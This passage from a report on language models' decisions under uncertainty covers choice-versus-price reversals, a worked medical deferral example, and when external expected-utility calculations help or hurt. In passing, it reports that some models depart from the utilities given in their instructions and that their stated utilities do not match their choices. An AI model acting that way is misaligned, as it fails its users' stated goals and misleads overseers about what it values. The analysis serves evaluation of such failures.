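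More reasoning seems to help, but the evidence is limited. In the first medical study, GPT-5 had smaller gaps at its high reasoning setting than at its minimal one on all four conditions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) also reports that reasoning and conversational models differed in their risky choices, based on tests of 20 systems. None of the four coherence studies compares old and new models on the same medical or insurance task, so their different results are weak evidence about whether models have improved over time.

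Newer models can still contradict themselves. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a forum post, describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In its opening example, a business can pursue either an 80% chance of a \$300 job or a 20% chance of a \$1,400 job. The models tended to choose the safer kind of option but set a higher selling price on the riskier kind. No utility function allows both, because the option with the higher expected utility should also have the higher minimum selling price. The prompts stated the probabilities, so bad forecasts cannot explain the reversal. A developer who inferred utilities from the choices would get a more cautious agent than one who inferred them from the prices.

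### Three ways to go wrong, and what a calculation repairs

A model can make the same bad decision because its probability is wrong, because it ignores a correct probability, or because it uses the wrong utilities. Suppose a patient's true chance of illness is 0.3, and the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed illness and 0.5 to a deferral. The expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for diagnosing health and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. The table compares the model's choice with the choice a program computes from the model's stated probability and the hospital's losses.

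| What went wrong | Stated probability | Model's choice (expected loss) | Program's choice (expected loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability is wrong | 0.05 | Healthy (1.2) | Healthy (1.2) |
| The model ignores its probability | 0.3 | Ill (0.7) | Defer (0.5) |
| The model serves the wrong utilities | 0.3 | Healthy (1.2) | Defer (0.5) |

**A model can choose coherently from wrong probabilities.** If it gives disease a probability of 0.05, diagnosing health has the lowest expected loss, so an external program that uses this probability makes the same mistake as the model. The contract study is the clearest real example of this failure. Only better probabilities can fix it, for instance ones corrected using recorded outcomes.

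An external calculation helps most when a model has good probabilities but ignores them. In the escalation tests, Qwen3.5-9B sometimes chose wrongly even when its prompt contained every number it needed. A program that multiplied and compared those numbers would have made none of these mistakes.

The model in the last row treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm. Its choices may be perfectly consistent, so a coherence test would not reveal that its utilities are wrong. Some real models have this problem, departing from the utilities given in their instructions. A program fixes it if the utilities come from the user or the hospital. If they come from the same model, the program may have the same problem. Models' reported utilities also match their actual choices poorly, which is a reason not to simply ask the model for them.

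An external calculation can also make decisions worse. In the example of 100 patients who all received a stated probability of 0.5, the model made 20 wrong diagnoses. A program that had only the stated probability could not tell the patients apart, so if it had to choose between the two diagnoses, it would give everyone the same one and make 50 mistakes. The strict medical test shows that stated probabilities do leave out some information that the model uses in its diagnoses, although usually much less than in this example.

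Correcting one error can also make results worse if that error was offsetting another. If Claude Sonnet 3.5's high cut-off was compensating for its overconfidence, a program that applied the correct cut-off of 0.5 to the same stated probabilities would accept too many contracts and probably earn less than the model did. The program would need recalibrated probabilities before the lower cut-off was likely to increase earnings. A developer can check for both problems by replaying recorded cases and comparing the average utility of the model's choices with that of the program's, using the user's utilities for both.
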